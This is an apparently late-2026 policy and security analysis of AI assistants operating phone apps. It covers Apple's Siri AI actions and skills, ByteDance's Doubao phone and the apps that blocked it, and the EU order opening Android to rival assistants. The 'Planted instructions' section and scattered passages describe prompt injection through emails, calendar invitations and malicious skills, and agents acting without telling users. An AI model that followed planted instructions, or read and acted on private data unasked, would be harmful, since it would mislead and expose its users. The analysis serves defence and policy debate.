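Fixed schemas left out many apps. At the June session, developers asked what to do with a time tracker that didn't quite fit a schema, or why finance had no schema. Apple's engineers suggested using whichever schemas fitted, letting Siri open the app's own search, or setting up shortcuts with fixed phrases. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) described only one use of Siri AI with other companies' apps in the latest beta, which was reading the battery level from electric-car apps. The feature didn't work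 for a colleague's car.

One developer asked the engineers why Apple hadn't let apps describe their abilities in ordinary text files, called skills, as other AI companies do. They answered that schemas make Siri behave consistently and provide security features. For instance, Siri should probably ask for confirmation before it sends money, and Apple can build that into a schema.

Five months later Apple offered both. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes Apple's 3 November notice of a preview in the iOS 27.3 beta. Any developer can now give Siri AI custom actions, such as booking a reservation or placing an order, and Siri can search any content in the index, whether or not it fits a schema. Developers can also write skills that explain how to combine several actions. Federico Viticci, one of the writers Tsai quotes, found in the beta's code that Siri first gets a list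 of skills with short descriptions, then loads a skill's full text when a request calls for it. Users often won't need to name the app. During a ride, for example, Siri will send "change the ride address" to the right company.

The preview has many limits. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) lists six languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Siri AI isn't available to children under 13 or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, where Apple is still talking to the authorities. Developers in the EU are excluded too, and in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, one asks Apple how to check an app's confirmations for customers elsewhere without being able to run Siri AI on a phone. Features that use Apple's servers have daily limits, which vary with demand and the complexity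 of requests. Apple plans to sell higher limits but hasn't announced prices.

According to *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026), developers can test these integrations internally now, but users will have to wait until the App Store accepts them in spring 2027.

### What the change does to the safeguards

Apple's automatic risk rating relies on schemas, but custom actions don't have to follow one. *Secure your app* first describes risk data as something all App Intents have, then explains that it technically belongs to the schemas. An Apple engineer gave similar guidance in another forum thread, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*. Siri may ask the user to confirm actions that follow a schema, and developers can request confirmation for other actions in their own code.

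Both sources describe the older system, and Apple may well have extended the rating since. If it hasn't, a custom action called "transfer money" would be protected only by whatever checks its developer added. The safer default would be to treat an unfamiliar action as risky until the developer has declared what it does. That would produce more prompts at first, and some developers would complain.

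Skills raise a different problem, because a skill is text from a third party that Siri is supposed to follow. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer whom Tsai quotes, describes skills as files inside the app. This gives some protection, because Apple's reviewers can read them before release, which they can't do with a calendar invitation. But a reviewer can't easily predict what a skill's text will make a language model do when it is combined with two other apps' data.

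Apple's security session covers outside attackers who target an honest app, but it has little on dishonest developers, who are the attackers in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A skill would give such a developer a more direct way to falsely tell an assistant that a task needs the user's address book.

### The airport trip with Siri

Suppose the 27.3 features have reached users, the ride company has written a custom booking action, and the mail and messaging apps follow Apple's schemas. The table lists the points where something can stop the errand.

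| Step | What iOS or Siri can do | What the target app can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks from the lock screen | iOS can require the phone to be unlocked | Set a stricter rule than Apple's default |
| Siri looks for the flight | Siri can ask which flight the user means | Leave the email out of the index, or return nothing |
| Siri chooses the booking action and fills in the pickup point, airport and time | iOS can ask the user to confirm | Offer no such action |
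| The ride app books the car | iOS can withhold the location if the user hasn't granted it to the ride app | Ask for a missing detail, request confirmation, require a login or refuse |
| Siri works out who Ana is | Siri can ask which Ana | Return no matching contact |
| Siri sends the text | iOS can ask the user to confirm | Request confirmation or refuse |

Siri has many points at which an action can be stopped, more than Gemini's screen automation has, but users can rely on some more than others. Siri can't run an action that the ride company never declared, and a rule that requires unlocking always applies. The ride app's own checks are equally reliable, because the booking runs the company's code. The older permissions still apply to that code, so the app needs its own location permission, just as it does when a person taps the screen.

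Siri's questions are less certain to appear, because Siri asks which Ana the user means only if the model detects two. Apps can also report manually sent messages to the system, and Siri uses this record to guess which app to use for which contact. The guess will usually be right and save the user a question. When it is wrong, the text about the airport goes to Ana in accounts, unless iOS asks for confirmation and the user reads the name.

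As on Android, "when I leave" is the difficult part of the request. Apple's App Intents sessions don't show Siri delaying a message until the user leaves. Even if Siri could do this, the phone might be locked by then, and a messaging app that requires unlocking would block the text.

### Planted instructions

Apple tells developers that solving indirect prompt injection "is an active research area" and divides the harm into two types. In data poisoning, the attacker changes an action's inputs. For example, a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker instead. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, but the assistant opens a malicious web page with the email's contents in the address.

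Declared actions are a fairly good defence against action poisoning. An attacker can choose only from the actions that installed apps declare, and the riskiest of these should require the user's confirmation. Declared actions help less against data poisoning. If a line in the airline's email changes "Terminal 2" to "Terminal 5", the result is an ordinary booking with a valid input, and a user asked to confirm it may not remember which terminal was right.

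Apple recommends several precautions to developers who build their own agents, and says how strong each one is. Marking untrusted text with special tags is worth doing, but an attacker can write text that gets around them. Removing personal details before the model reads them works better, because the model can't leak what it never received. Apple also provides a checkpoint that runs before every action the agent attempts. If the developer's code raises an error there, the action doesn't happen, whatever the model has read. Apple recommends starting with such fixed rules because people can audit them.

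The speakers say Apple used "some of these" in Siri AI but don't specify which. They also give no test results, so nobody can tell from the companies' own figures whether Siri or Gemini is harder to mislead.

### Passing data from one app to another

Some requests require moving content from one app to another, such as "Text my wife her plane ticket," one of Apple's examples. Apple's mechanism for this is Transferable. The first app's developer chooses what it can export and in which formats, and the second app's developer chooses what it will accept. For example, UnicornChat exports a contact as a standard description of a person, which a calling app can use to phone them.

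This lets developers control what their apps share, but not who receives it. One of Apple's engineers told developers that they are "always in control of what gets shared with whom", but in its schema session Apple says of the same mechanism, "Your app doesn't need to know what happens next." For example, an airline that lets Siri export tickets can't approve sending one to the passenger's wife and refuse sending it to a stranger.

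Some data may move between apps without a formal export. Since the model writes the inputs for each action, it can read a departure time in the mail app and put it into the ride app's "time" field. It could also put the booking reference into a note for the driver. Apple's sessions describe no check for inputs that contain more than the task requires.

The number of possible combinations is large. TWiT.tv's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), a podcast summary, mentions a cap of about 40 actions per app. For k apps with m actions each, the number of ways to follow an action in one app with an action in another is

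k × (k − 1) × m²

Three apps that each declare the maximum of 40 actions produce 3 × 2 × 40² = 9,600 ordered pairs of actions from different apps. Most of these pairs make no sense, because the first action's output doesn't fit the second's input. But two actions that are harmless separately, such as "find email" and "post publicly", can do damage together. App Store reviewers look at one app at a time, so catching such pairs depends on the risk rating when the request is made.

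### What leaves the phone

Siri AI runs partly on the phone and partly on servers. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) reports that Apple's most powerful on-device model runs only on the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro models. Developers who build their own agents can choose between an on-device model that handles 4,096 tokens (fragments of words) at a time and a larger model on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers that handles about 32,000.

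Apple doesn't explain in its developer sessions which parts of a request to Siri itself go to a server. It says that only "the system" can access indexed content, which rules out other apps but doesn't make clear whether the system includes Apple's servers. A company that makes a mail app would want to know this before adding every customer's messages to the index.

### A split permission on the Mac

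Apple lets outside programs operate other apps' screens on the Mac but not on the iPhone. Cross (2026), in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, reports that the second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, split the permission for this, "Device Control and Data Access", into "Accessibility" and "System & App Protection Override". Three days later, Google released a feature that lets Gemini operate Mac apps.

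Cross thinks the timing was deliberate but offers no evidence. Cross also writes that the split lets users limit an assistant to particular apps, which doesn't follow from having two switches instead of one. Judging by the switches' names, the split more likely lets users allow an assistant to press buttons without also letting it override the protections on other apps' data. That would be a modest improvement that Android, with its single accessibility switch, still lacks.

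### What the iPhone gives up

Declared actions restore the developer's role in multi-party consent. Like AppFunctions, they also expose less data than screen automation does, and mistakes can't spread as far.

Relying on declared actions limits which apps Siri can operate. Gemini can already operate some apps with no work by their developers, while most of what Siri will do in other companies' apps depends on those companies writing the actions and Apple accepting them. A disabled user may find that the developer of the one app they need has declared no actions.

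Developers will also consider their own interests when choosing which actions to declare. A ride company has good reason to let Siri book a car, but much less reason to declare an action that returns only the price, because Siri could then compare it with competitors' prices.

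## The Doubao phone and the apps that shut it out

Siri can use only the actions that other companies choose to declare. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, took the opposite approach with a phone whose assistant operated other companies' apps without asking those companies first. Within days, some of the largest apps in China were logging the phone's users out or telling them to turn the assistant off.

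### The first week

ByteDance and ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 at 3,499 yuan, or about $495. It was a preview for developers and people in the industry, and it sold out. ZTE made the phone, and ByteDance supplied the assistant, Doubao, which has the same name as ByteDance's chatbot. According to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), the official demonstration showed Doubao comparing prices across rival shopping apps and booking a restaurant.

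By 3 December, users were complaining that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out after Doubao tried to use it. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing. Users of Alibaba's shopping app Taobao encountered forced logouts, crashes and checks that they were human, and the payment app Alipay also restricted the phone.

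WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security measures. Doubao's team denied any hacking. It said the assistant needed the user's authorization to operate the phone, would not make payments or verify the user's identity, and did not store screen content in the cloud for training. Both accounts could be true, because a system built to stop fraud might block an unfamiliar assistant without anyone at Tencent deciding to block it.

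ByteDance soon turned off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. On 5 December it also restricted the assistant in financial apps, some games, and apps that reward users for activity, according to DoNews' *豆包手机助手*, a page of dated news summaries. ByteDance said it wanted to work out rules with the app makers.

### A permission that needs no app's agreement

Doubao could operate other apps because it held INJECT_EVENTS, an Android signature permission that lets a program produce touches and key presses in any app. An ordinary program can do so only in its own windows. The permission covers only input, though press reports often describe it as a right to read the screen too. An assistant also needs some way to get screenshots.

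In *What If ByteDance’s Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?*, Ma (2025) explains that the manufacturer signs the assistant with its own private system key, which makes the assistant part of the operating system. Android checks that the signatures match and grants the INJECT_EVENTS permission. WeChat's developers have no part in this check. This arrangement makes sense for the system components that normally hold the permission, because the manufacturer wrote them and is responsible for them, but ZTE extended it to an AI model from another company.

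Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, finds no rule that stops other manufacturers from doing the same. Google's ban on autonomous apps wouldn't stop them, since it covers the accessibility service and Google Play, and China blocks Google. The main obstacle was the manufacturers' reluctance. Most that ByteDance approached declined to give it such deep access, partly because they saw it as a competitor. But ByteDance needed only one to agree, and ZTE had less to protect because its phone business had shrunk badly.

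The table compares INJECT_EVENTS with the accessibility service, which trojans and independent assistants have used for similar purposes.

| | Accessibility service | INJECT_EVENTS on the Doubao phone |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The user, in the settings | The manufacturer, by signing the assistant |
| Input | Taps, swipes and text in other apps | Touches and key presses in any app |
| Reading | A list of the items on the screen, and screenshots | None; the assistant gets screenshots by other means |
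| What the user sees | A system warning and a switch | Doubao's own request for authorization; no Android switch for the permission |
| Where it works | Normally on the screen in front of the user | In the background as well |
| What a target app can do | Hide sensitive parts from services that aren't accessibility tools | Restrict the assistant or the phone by its own means |

The accessibility service isn't necessarily more transparent in practice. According to Sacks, a Chinese research institute studied six phones with AI agents and found that the agents used accessibility permissions to read private screens and act without notifying the user. Some phones turned the access off after a task, but others left it on after the agent had hailed a car.

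The INJECT_EVENTS permission also doesn't limit an assistant to the apps that a task needs, whereas Google's Computer Control confines it to a session with a few named apps. ByteDance can write such limits into Doubao itself. The Aura paper, which proposes a design for phone agents, analyses the Doubao phone partly because the permission lacks these limits.

### Whether the user's word is enough

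ByteDance argues that Doubao acts only on the user's command, so the user's authorization should be enough. A legal commentary, 第一财经's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), defends this with the example of a person who tells an assistant to book a window seat from Beijing to Hangzhou. If the airline app also had to consent, the person could lawfully press the search button, but an assistant could not lawfully press it for them. The commentary adds that an assistant's maker can't realistically negotiate with thousands of apps, some of which belong to its competitors.

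This argument is persuasive for a plane ticket but less so for a group chat, which contains messages from people who never agreed to let ByteDance's model read them. According to an industry expert whom Sacks cites, Doubao sends an image of the screen to the cloud at each step of a task that needs planning, though the servers don't keep it. Users were worried anyway. In one popular video, a bank balance from the phone also appeared on other devices where the owner had logged in to Doubao.

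The app companies have mostly not explained their refusals. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) suggests reasons that differ by industry. Messaging apps hold private conversations, shopping apps have to deal with mistaken orders and refunds, and games have to prevent cheating. Banks have strict duties to verify who is making a payment, and Sacks writes that they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. Tencent's terms also forbid unauthorized software and systems in its games. A company that has to compensate customers or repair their accounts can fairly claim some say over how software uses its app.

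But the companies also had money at stake. Someone who asks Doubao for the cheapest phone case doesn't see Taobao's advertisements or browse its recommendations. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University whom Sacks quotes, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Tencent has also guarded WeChat before, citing privacy. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over an AI feature that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links from workplace apps owned by Alibaba and ByteDance.

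The companies' other deals are better evidence of their motives than their history is. *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026), a self-published column, reports that WeChat began letting AI use services inside its app in June 2026, and that the first companies to test this included the food delivery company Meituan and the ride company Didi. Both later refused Doubao. So they don't object to AI placing orders if it goes through an interface they have agreed to. This preference is reasonable for security, and it also protects their business. A fairer test of their motives would be whether they offer ByteDance the same interface on the same terms.

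### Who pays for a mistake

The industry has no clear standard for dividing responsibility among the assistant's maker, the app and the user, according to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Suppose a user asks Doubao for a car to the airport and it books one to the wrong airport. The ride company received a valid order from the user's account and sent a driver. But ByteDance's model chose the destination without the user's input, and ZTE gave the model the power to press the button.

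第一财经's commentary starts from the agency rules in China's Civil Code, under which what an agent does within its authority binds the person it represents. An AI assistant isn't a legal person, but the commentary argues by analogy that its bookings should count as the user's own. If so, the ride company could probably keep the fare, and the customer would have to take the matter up with ByteDance. This would protect companies that accept orders in good faith, so it weakens their argument that liability alone justifies a veto.

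The analogy works less well when the user's instructions are vague or a stranger's text misleads the model. The commentary concedes that a broad authorization given once may not match a particular task. At a Fudan University seminar, Bao Dingyurui of Renmin University proposed treating an assistant's statements as the user's, perhaps with exceptions for public safety and major personal or property interests. Li Shigang of Fudan objected that a vague exception would leave sellers unsure whether a sale was final.

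These disputes could be common. 深眸财经's *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026), a business column, reports that the makers of the second Doubao phone claim a success rate of more than 80% in situations they chose themselves. At exactly 80%, a person who makes ten requests a day would see an average of two failures. Most would only waste time, because the assistant would stop without buying anything, but with hundreds of thousands of users, even rare mistaken purchases would keep customer service busy.

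The second phone asks for a fingerprint on a dedicated AI button before sensitive actions such as payments. The fingerprint is good evidence that the owner was present and agreed to something, but not that they noticed details such as the airport. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at the Fudan seminar, recommended that companies also keep complete logs of what their assistants do. Users would need access to those logs, because otherwise ByteDance would hold the best evidence in a dispute about its own product.

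### A second phone, with a way to refuse

ByteDance and ZTE spent much of 2026 turning the preview into an ordinary product. In February, Doubao's team dismissed reports of a security flaw as malicious exaggeration and said it had strengthened the assistant's protection. The new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, received its network licence on 1 September and went on sale on 16 September for 5,999 yuan.

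Two days before the sale, ByteDance introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers state whether Doubao may operate their apps. They can allow or refuse everything, or set separate limits on screenshots, simulated input and changes to content (凤凰网科技, *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*, 2026). They can also set rules for particular pages and purposes.

For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed to it. On the day the phone went on sale, a 每日经济新闻 reporter tried to have Doubao post, order food and shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan and Taobao, but it couldn't operate any of them (*豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026).

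Since 14 October, ByteDance has treated a developer's silence as permission, though it is opening apps gradually according to their risk. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days. But because the developer has to opt out, a small company that never read ByteDance's email may find Doubao in its app without having made a decision. Google documents no way for developers to refuse Computer Control.

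*AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by state television's 央视新闻, compares SAEP with the robots protocol, which websites use to declare which pages search engines may collect. The robots protocol also began as a voluntary proposal and became an industry standard. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the broadcaster that SAEP could replace conflicts after the fact with negotiation beforehand, but that turning one company's initiative into a standard would require guidance from regulators. For now, SAEP is ByteDance's own promise, so a developer's refusal applies only to Doubao.

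SAEP also doesn't guarantee that apps will work when people use them by hand. From 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was logging them out. Doubao's team said the assistant had not touched the game. The cause was still unconfirmed by mid-October, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026).

### Who refused

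ByteDance published the list of refusals on 14 October. According to 极客公园, it had 153 apps at first and 155 after updates that day, though Yicai counted 151. Tencent accounted for 66 of the 155, Alibaba for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and Meituan for 11. Together, these four groups accounted for 114, or 74%. DeepSeek and Kimi, two rival AI assistants, also refused.

极客公园 suggests companies that depend on people spending time in their apps were more likely to refuse. The shopping company JD.com, which focuses more on completed sales, was not on the list, and neither were the video service iQiyi or the apps that control several makes of car. If security were the only concern, banks and car makers would probably have been the first to refuse. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Merchants Bank had refused, but most large state banks had not. Absence from the list doesn't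 mean a company agreed, and these banks may have seen no hurry because ByteDance had already restricted financial apps and planned to open up access to apps according to risk.

The airport trip would be awkward on this phone. Doubao could book the car through Caocao, one of the few ride companies to join, but not through Didi. It couldn't text Ana on WeChat, where most people in China would expect the message. The user could still open WeChat and send it by hand.

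### What Chinese rules require

Chinese lawyers use the term "dual authorization" for the idea that an assistant needs consent from both the user and the app. According to 第一财经, the idea comes from rulings that judges made in individual unfair competition cases before the legislature had written specific rules on data. No statute makes it a general requirement. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 refers to the consent of the person the data describes, not of the company that stores it.

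The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, is harder to read in ByteDance's favour. Article 13 forbids businesses to use fraud, coercion, or the avoidance or breaking of technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. 第一财经 takes this to mean that the law judges conduct and doesn't require permission in advance. But the owner of an app with a technical block could cite the same wording against an assistant that got around it. Chi Cheng took a middle position, arguing that not every workaround is illegal and not everything a user wants is legitimate.

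| Date | Measure | Whether it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Yes | The individual's consent to the use of personal data |
| 2025 | Revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Yes | Improper ways of obtaining another business's data |
| 1 December 2025 | Guidelines from an industry standards committee | No | Agents must not bypass an app's verification by imitating the user |
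| June 2026 | Seven national standards on connecting agents | No, they are guidance | Agents' identity, discovery, interaction and use of tools |
| July 2026 | Plan for a national standard on agent safety | Not yet; it will be mandatory | Basic safety requirements for agents offered to the public |
| 14 September 2026 | SAEP | Only as ByteDance's own promise | An app's right to refuse Doubao |

The industry committee published its guidelines on the day the first phone went on sale. They contained the principle that ByteDance's critics wanted, but nobody had to follow it. The seven standards of June 2026, which 赵 (2026) describes in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, would make it easier for an app to identify an assistant and whoever is responsible for it. They are better suited to assistants that call declared functions than to those that tap on screens.

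Regulators have approved the product, but their approvals don't require Tencent to let Doubao into WeChat. In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China published registrations for on-device AI from seven companies, including Apple, Huawei and Nubia, and the industry ministry later licensed the NaviX Ultra to connect to phone networks.

*你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that most speakers at the Fudan seminar thought an app should not demand a second consent for everyday errands but could reasonably add a check for payments. Zhai Wei, a law professor, added that a dominant platform might break antitrust law if it shut assistants out without good reason, but a second lawyer warned that dominance is hard to prove in a Chinese court. The article quotes nobody from Tencent or Alibaba. The speakers also drew on an August 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity,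 whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, reasoning that the user was the one visiting the site. That ruling was based on an American law against computer intrusion and has no force in China.

The mandatory standard could matter most. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that the state-owned phone company China Mobile is leading the drafting with two other bodies, under the Cyberspace Administration, and that the standard will give regulators a legal basis for testing agents and admitting them to the market. Loss of control over permissions is among the risks that prompted it. In November, *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (人民网, 2026) reported that agents preinstalled on phones would need some form of certification. The drafters could require a person to confirm every payment without letting apps block an agent's other actions. That would meet the banks' most serious objection and still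 let Doubao look up a train.

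## The European Union's order to open Android to rival assistants

In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to let competing assistants use the Android features that Gemini uses. As a result, assistants in the EU may soon be able to operate apps on Android phones without a manufacturer's agreement. ByteDance, by contrast, got deep access to a phone because one manufacturer agreed to sign its assistant.

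### A duty to share the operating system

The order rests on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for gatekeepers, very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The DMA sets their duties in advance. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, contrasts this with ordinary antitrust enforcement, which can take a decade to produce a remedy.

Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that Android controls. In practice, a rival's assistant should be able to use a feature as well as Gemini can. The one exception is that Google may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, provided it justifies them. Much of the argument over the order is about how broad that exception is.

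The European Commission used a procedure called specification, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper must do to meet a duty. The Commission has six months to complete the procedure, according to its public consultation page, *DMA.100220*. It opened the case on 27 January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted the final ones on 16 July. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes the measures as legally binding, but the procedure can't end in a fine because it doesn't examine whether Google has broken the law.

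The European Commission's reasons are about competition. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, and the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company) describes many of the features an assistant needs as "almost exclusively available to Gemini". Independent assistants could use the accessibility service as a substitute until Google Play's ban on autonomous apps took effect in January 2026.

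### Eleven features in four groups

The table follows the Commission's list. The last column marks the five features for which Google may require certification.

| Group | Feature | What an assistant could do with it | Position before the order takes effect | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over the current app and use what is on the screen | Google can reserve it for services such as Circle to Search | No |
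| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its name, even with the display off | Google can reserve it for Gemini and Google Assistant | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Google's services have it through a system called AppSearch | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unasked, based on the screen, location and so on | Google's services have it, for example in Magic Cue | Yes |
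| Context | Ambient data | Follow the microphone, camera, screen and speakers in real time | Rivals lack Google's level of access | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps offer | Google reserves AppFunctions for its own assistants | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps on a virtual display | Google reserves Computer Control for its own services | Yes |
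| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Rivals lack Google's level of access | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | Open to others, but with no guarantee of equal performance | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Run its own models on the phone's hardware | Google's own models have better conditions | No |
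| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while off the screen | Google's apps have wider access | No |

Only some of these are permissions as Android defines them. Screen automation and structured actions depend on named permissions that Android currently gives only to approved assistants. The wake word is less clear-cut because, according to Android's documentation, the assistant the user has selected can listen for one. The order also removes that condition, since Google may not require an assistant to hold a default role for access.

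*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, counts 12 features instead of 11. The April draft had 13, and the commentary treats only proactive suggestions as dropped. It counts "integration with first-party services" as a feature that survived under a new name, but the Commission no longer lists it separately and puts access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps under structured integration.

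The airport trip would use features from all four groups. The user would call the assistant by its wake word. The assistant would find the flight through the mail app's stored data or functions, and book the car through a function or the ride app's screens. It would then need background execution and some knowledge of the user's location to text Ana at the right moment. An assistant with only the uncertified features could listen and wait, but would have trouble doing the errand.

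Google has to provide all this for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and without extra settings or prompts that make a rival harder to use. When Google adds something to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services. That rule could give Google a reason to withhold new functions from Europe. Google extended Gemini's screen automation to more countries in November 2026, none of them in the EU.

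### The app's own consent

The Commission requires both the user and the target app's developer to agree before structured actions and stored data are shared. Developers therefore keep their role in Android's multi-party consent. A bank that offers no payment function to assistants would not have to offer one to Gemini's rivals.

The Commission says screen automation needs only the user's consent. Google documents no way for a developer to keep Gemini out of its app, and the order would give Gemini's competitors the same access. A ride company that objects to one assistant operating its app may soon have to deal with several. The Commission expects app developers to benefit from more engagement. Many may, but Taobao and WeChat evidently did not expect to benefit when Doubao arrived.

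### How an assistant qualifies

The Commission classifies the five features as restricted and allows Google to set eligibility conditions for them "in exceptional circumstances". The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must concern privacy, security or integrity. Google may not add commercial requirements.

Under the measures, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, an assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". It must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act autonomously on the user's intent, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have processes for monitoring the assistant's resilience. Google may therefore require a rival assistant to show the same autonomy that bars it from using the accessibility service on Google Play.

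Either Google or an independent body it approves can assess an applicant, and has four weeks from receiving the application to do so. Google can also revoke a certificate, and it appoints the body that hears appeals.

As a step short of revocation, Google may temporarily cut a certified assistant off from the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can immediately harm users. This power would be useful if an assistant began emptying bank accounts, since waiting for each user to notice and withdraw consent would be much too slow. But the wording seems to fit a dishonest developer better than an honest one whose assistant has a newly discovered weakness. After the calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini, Google took about 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. A rival in the same position would want to know whether it could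 keep its access for that long.

The regime does not cover ambient data, even though a live feed of the microphone, camera and screen is about as sensitive as anything on a phone. Rivals get this data under the same consent and awareness rules as Google. This makes some sense because Android already has runtime prompts and indicators for the camera and microphone, but no comparable control over what an assistant does with a ride app. However, few people notice the indicators, so this safeguard protects users less than it appears to.

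### The timetable

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft terms for certification, and the Commission and outside companies comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | All the features work for rivals, apart from concurrent wake words |
| 1 August 2028 | Several assistants can listen for their own wake words at once |

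The August dates are the latest allowed. Google has to include most of the features in Android 18 and the concurrent wake words in Android 19. An assistant's developer that applies on the first possible day should have an answer by 29 May 2027, about two months before the deadline for opening the features. That leaves little time to fix a problem and apply again.

As of early December 2026, the draft terms were not due for another two months, so the most important part of the regime was still undefined.

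### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants "already safely access Android's capabilities" and that phone makers play a key role in vetting them. It accused the Commission of "granting external apps sensitive and powerful device permissions without these safeguards".

In August, Google's two heads of Android security returned to the subject in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They accept that interoperability fits Android's history, but argue that the final measures "undermine Android's foundational" security. Google expects fraud, malware and privacy breaches, according to MLex's summary of the post, *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026). Google wants itself and the manufacturers to remain responsible for vetting,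 certification and enforcement.

Apple had also objected to the April draft. It alleged legal errors, including that the Commission wanted interoperability to go beyond what a gatekeeper does with its own services.

The Commission replied that the measures contain "robust safeguards" for privacy, device integrity and security. In its Q&A, it adds that users decide which assistants get access, and that every assistant is still subject to EU data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products. Teresa Ribera, who is responsible for competition policy, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of the data they share (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*).

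Both sides overstate their case. Google's complaint about missing safeguards is hard to reconcile with rules that let Google draft the security conditions and suspend an assistant. Vetting by phone makers is also a weak standard to defend, since they decided whether to give Doubao deep access partly on the basis of commercial interests.

But Ribera could not have known in July how well the safeguards would work, because nobody had written the criteria. User consent will do little to make up for this, because people can decide whether to trust an assistant's maker with their email but cannot judge how the assistant will respond to a hostile calendar invitation.

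The danger also depends on how Google chooses to build the access, since the order leaves that decision to the company. If rivals get Computer Control in its current form, its limits will apply to them too, including sessions restricted to named apps and no ability to answer runtime prompts. That would be much safer than the accessibility setting that trojans rely on.

### The appeal

Google has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, along with a separate order to share search data (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). It argues that the two orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). Google also argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible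 harm'*). The "irreversible harm" in the Euronews headline refers to people's search queries, not to assistants.

No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. Under EU law, a decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it, so Google still has to prepare its draft terms.

Apple's experience suggests that challenging the law itself is difficult. When Apple contested its designation as a gatekeeper, the General Court dismissed the case and ruled Apple's argument against the interoperability provision inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A second Apple case may be the more relevant test. It challenges the Commission's specification decision on iOS, according to *Legal Corner* (2026) from FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software.

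### A competitor as examiner

Wolters Kluwer's commentary, by contrast, argues that the order leaves Google too much control. The five restricted features are almost exactly those that matter most to a rival, because they let an assistant understand what is happening and act on it. A competitor can't match Gemini at either until it has its certificate. Google, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, writes the conditions, approves the outside certifiers and picks the appeal body.

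The commentary also criticizes the conditions as difficult to check. The Commission can verify whether an app has a particular permission or whether an API, a documented way for one program to call another, works as described. But a person has to judge whether an assistant is "adequately" hardened, and the Commission then has to judge whether that person was fair.

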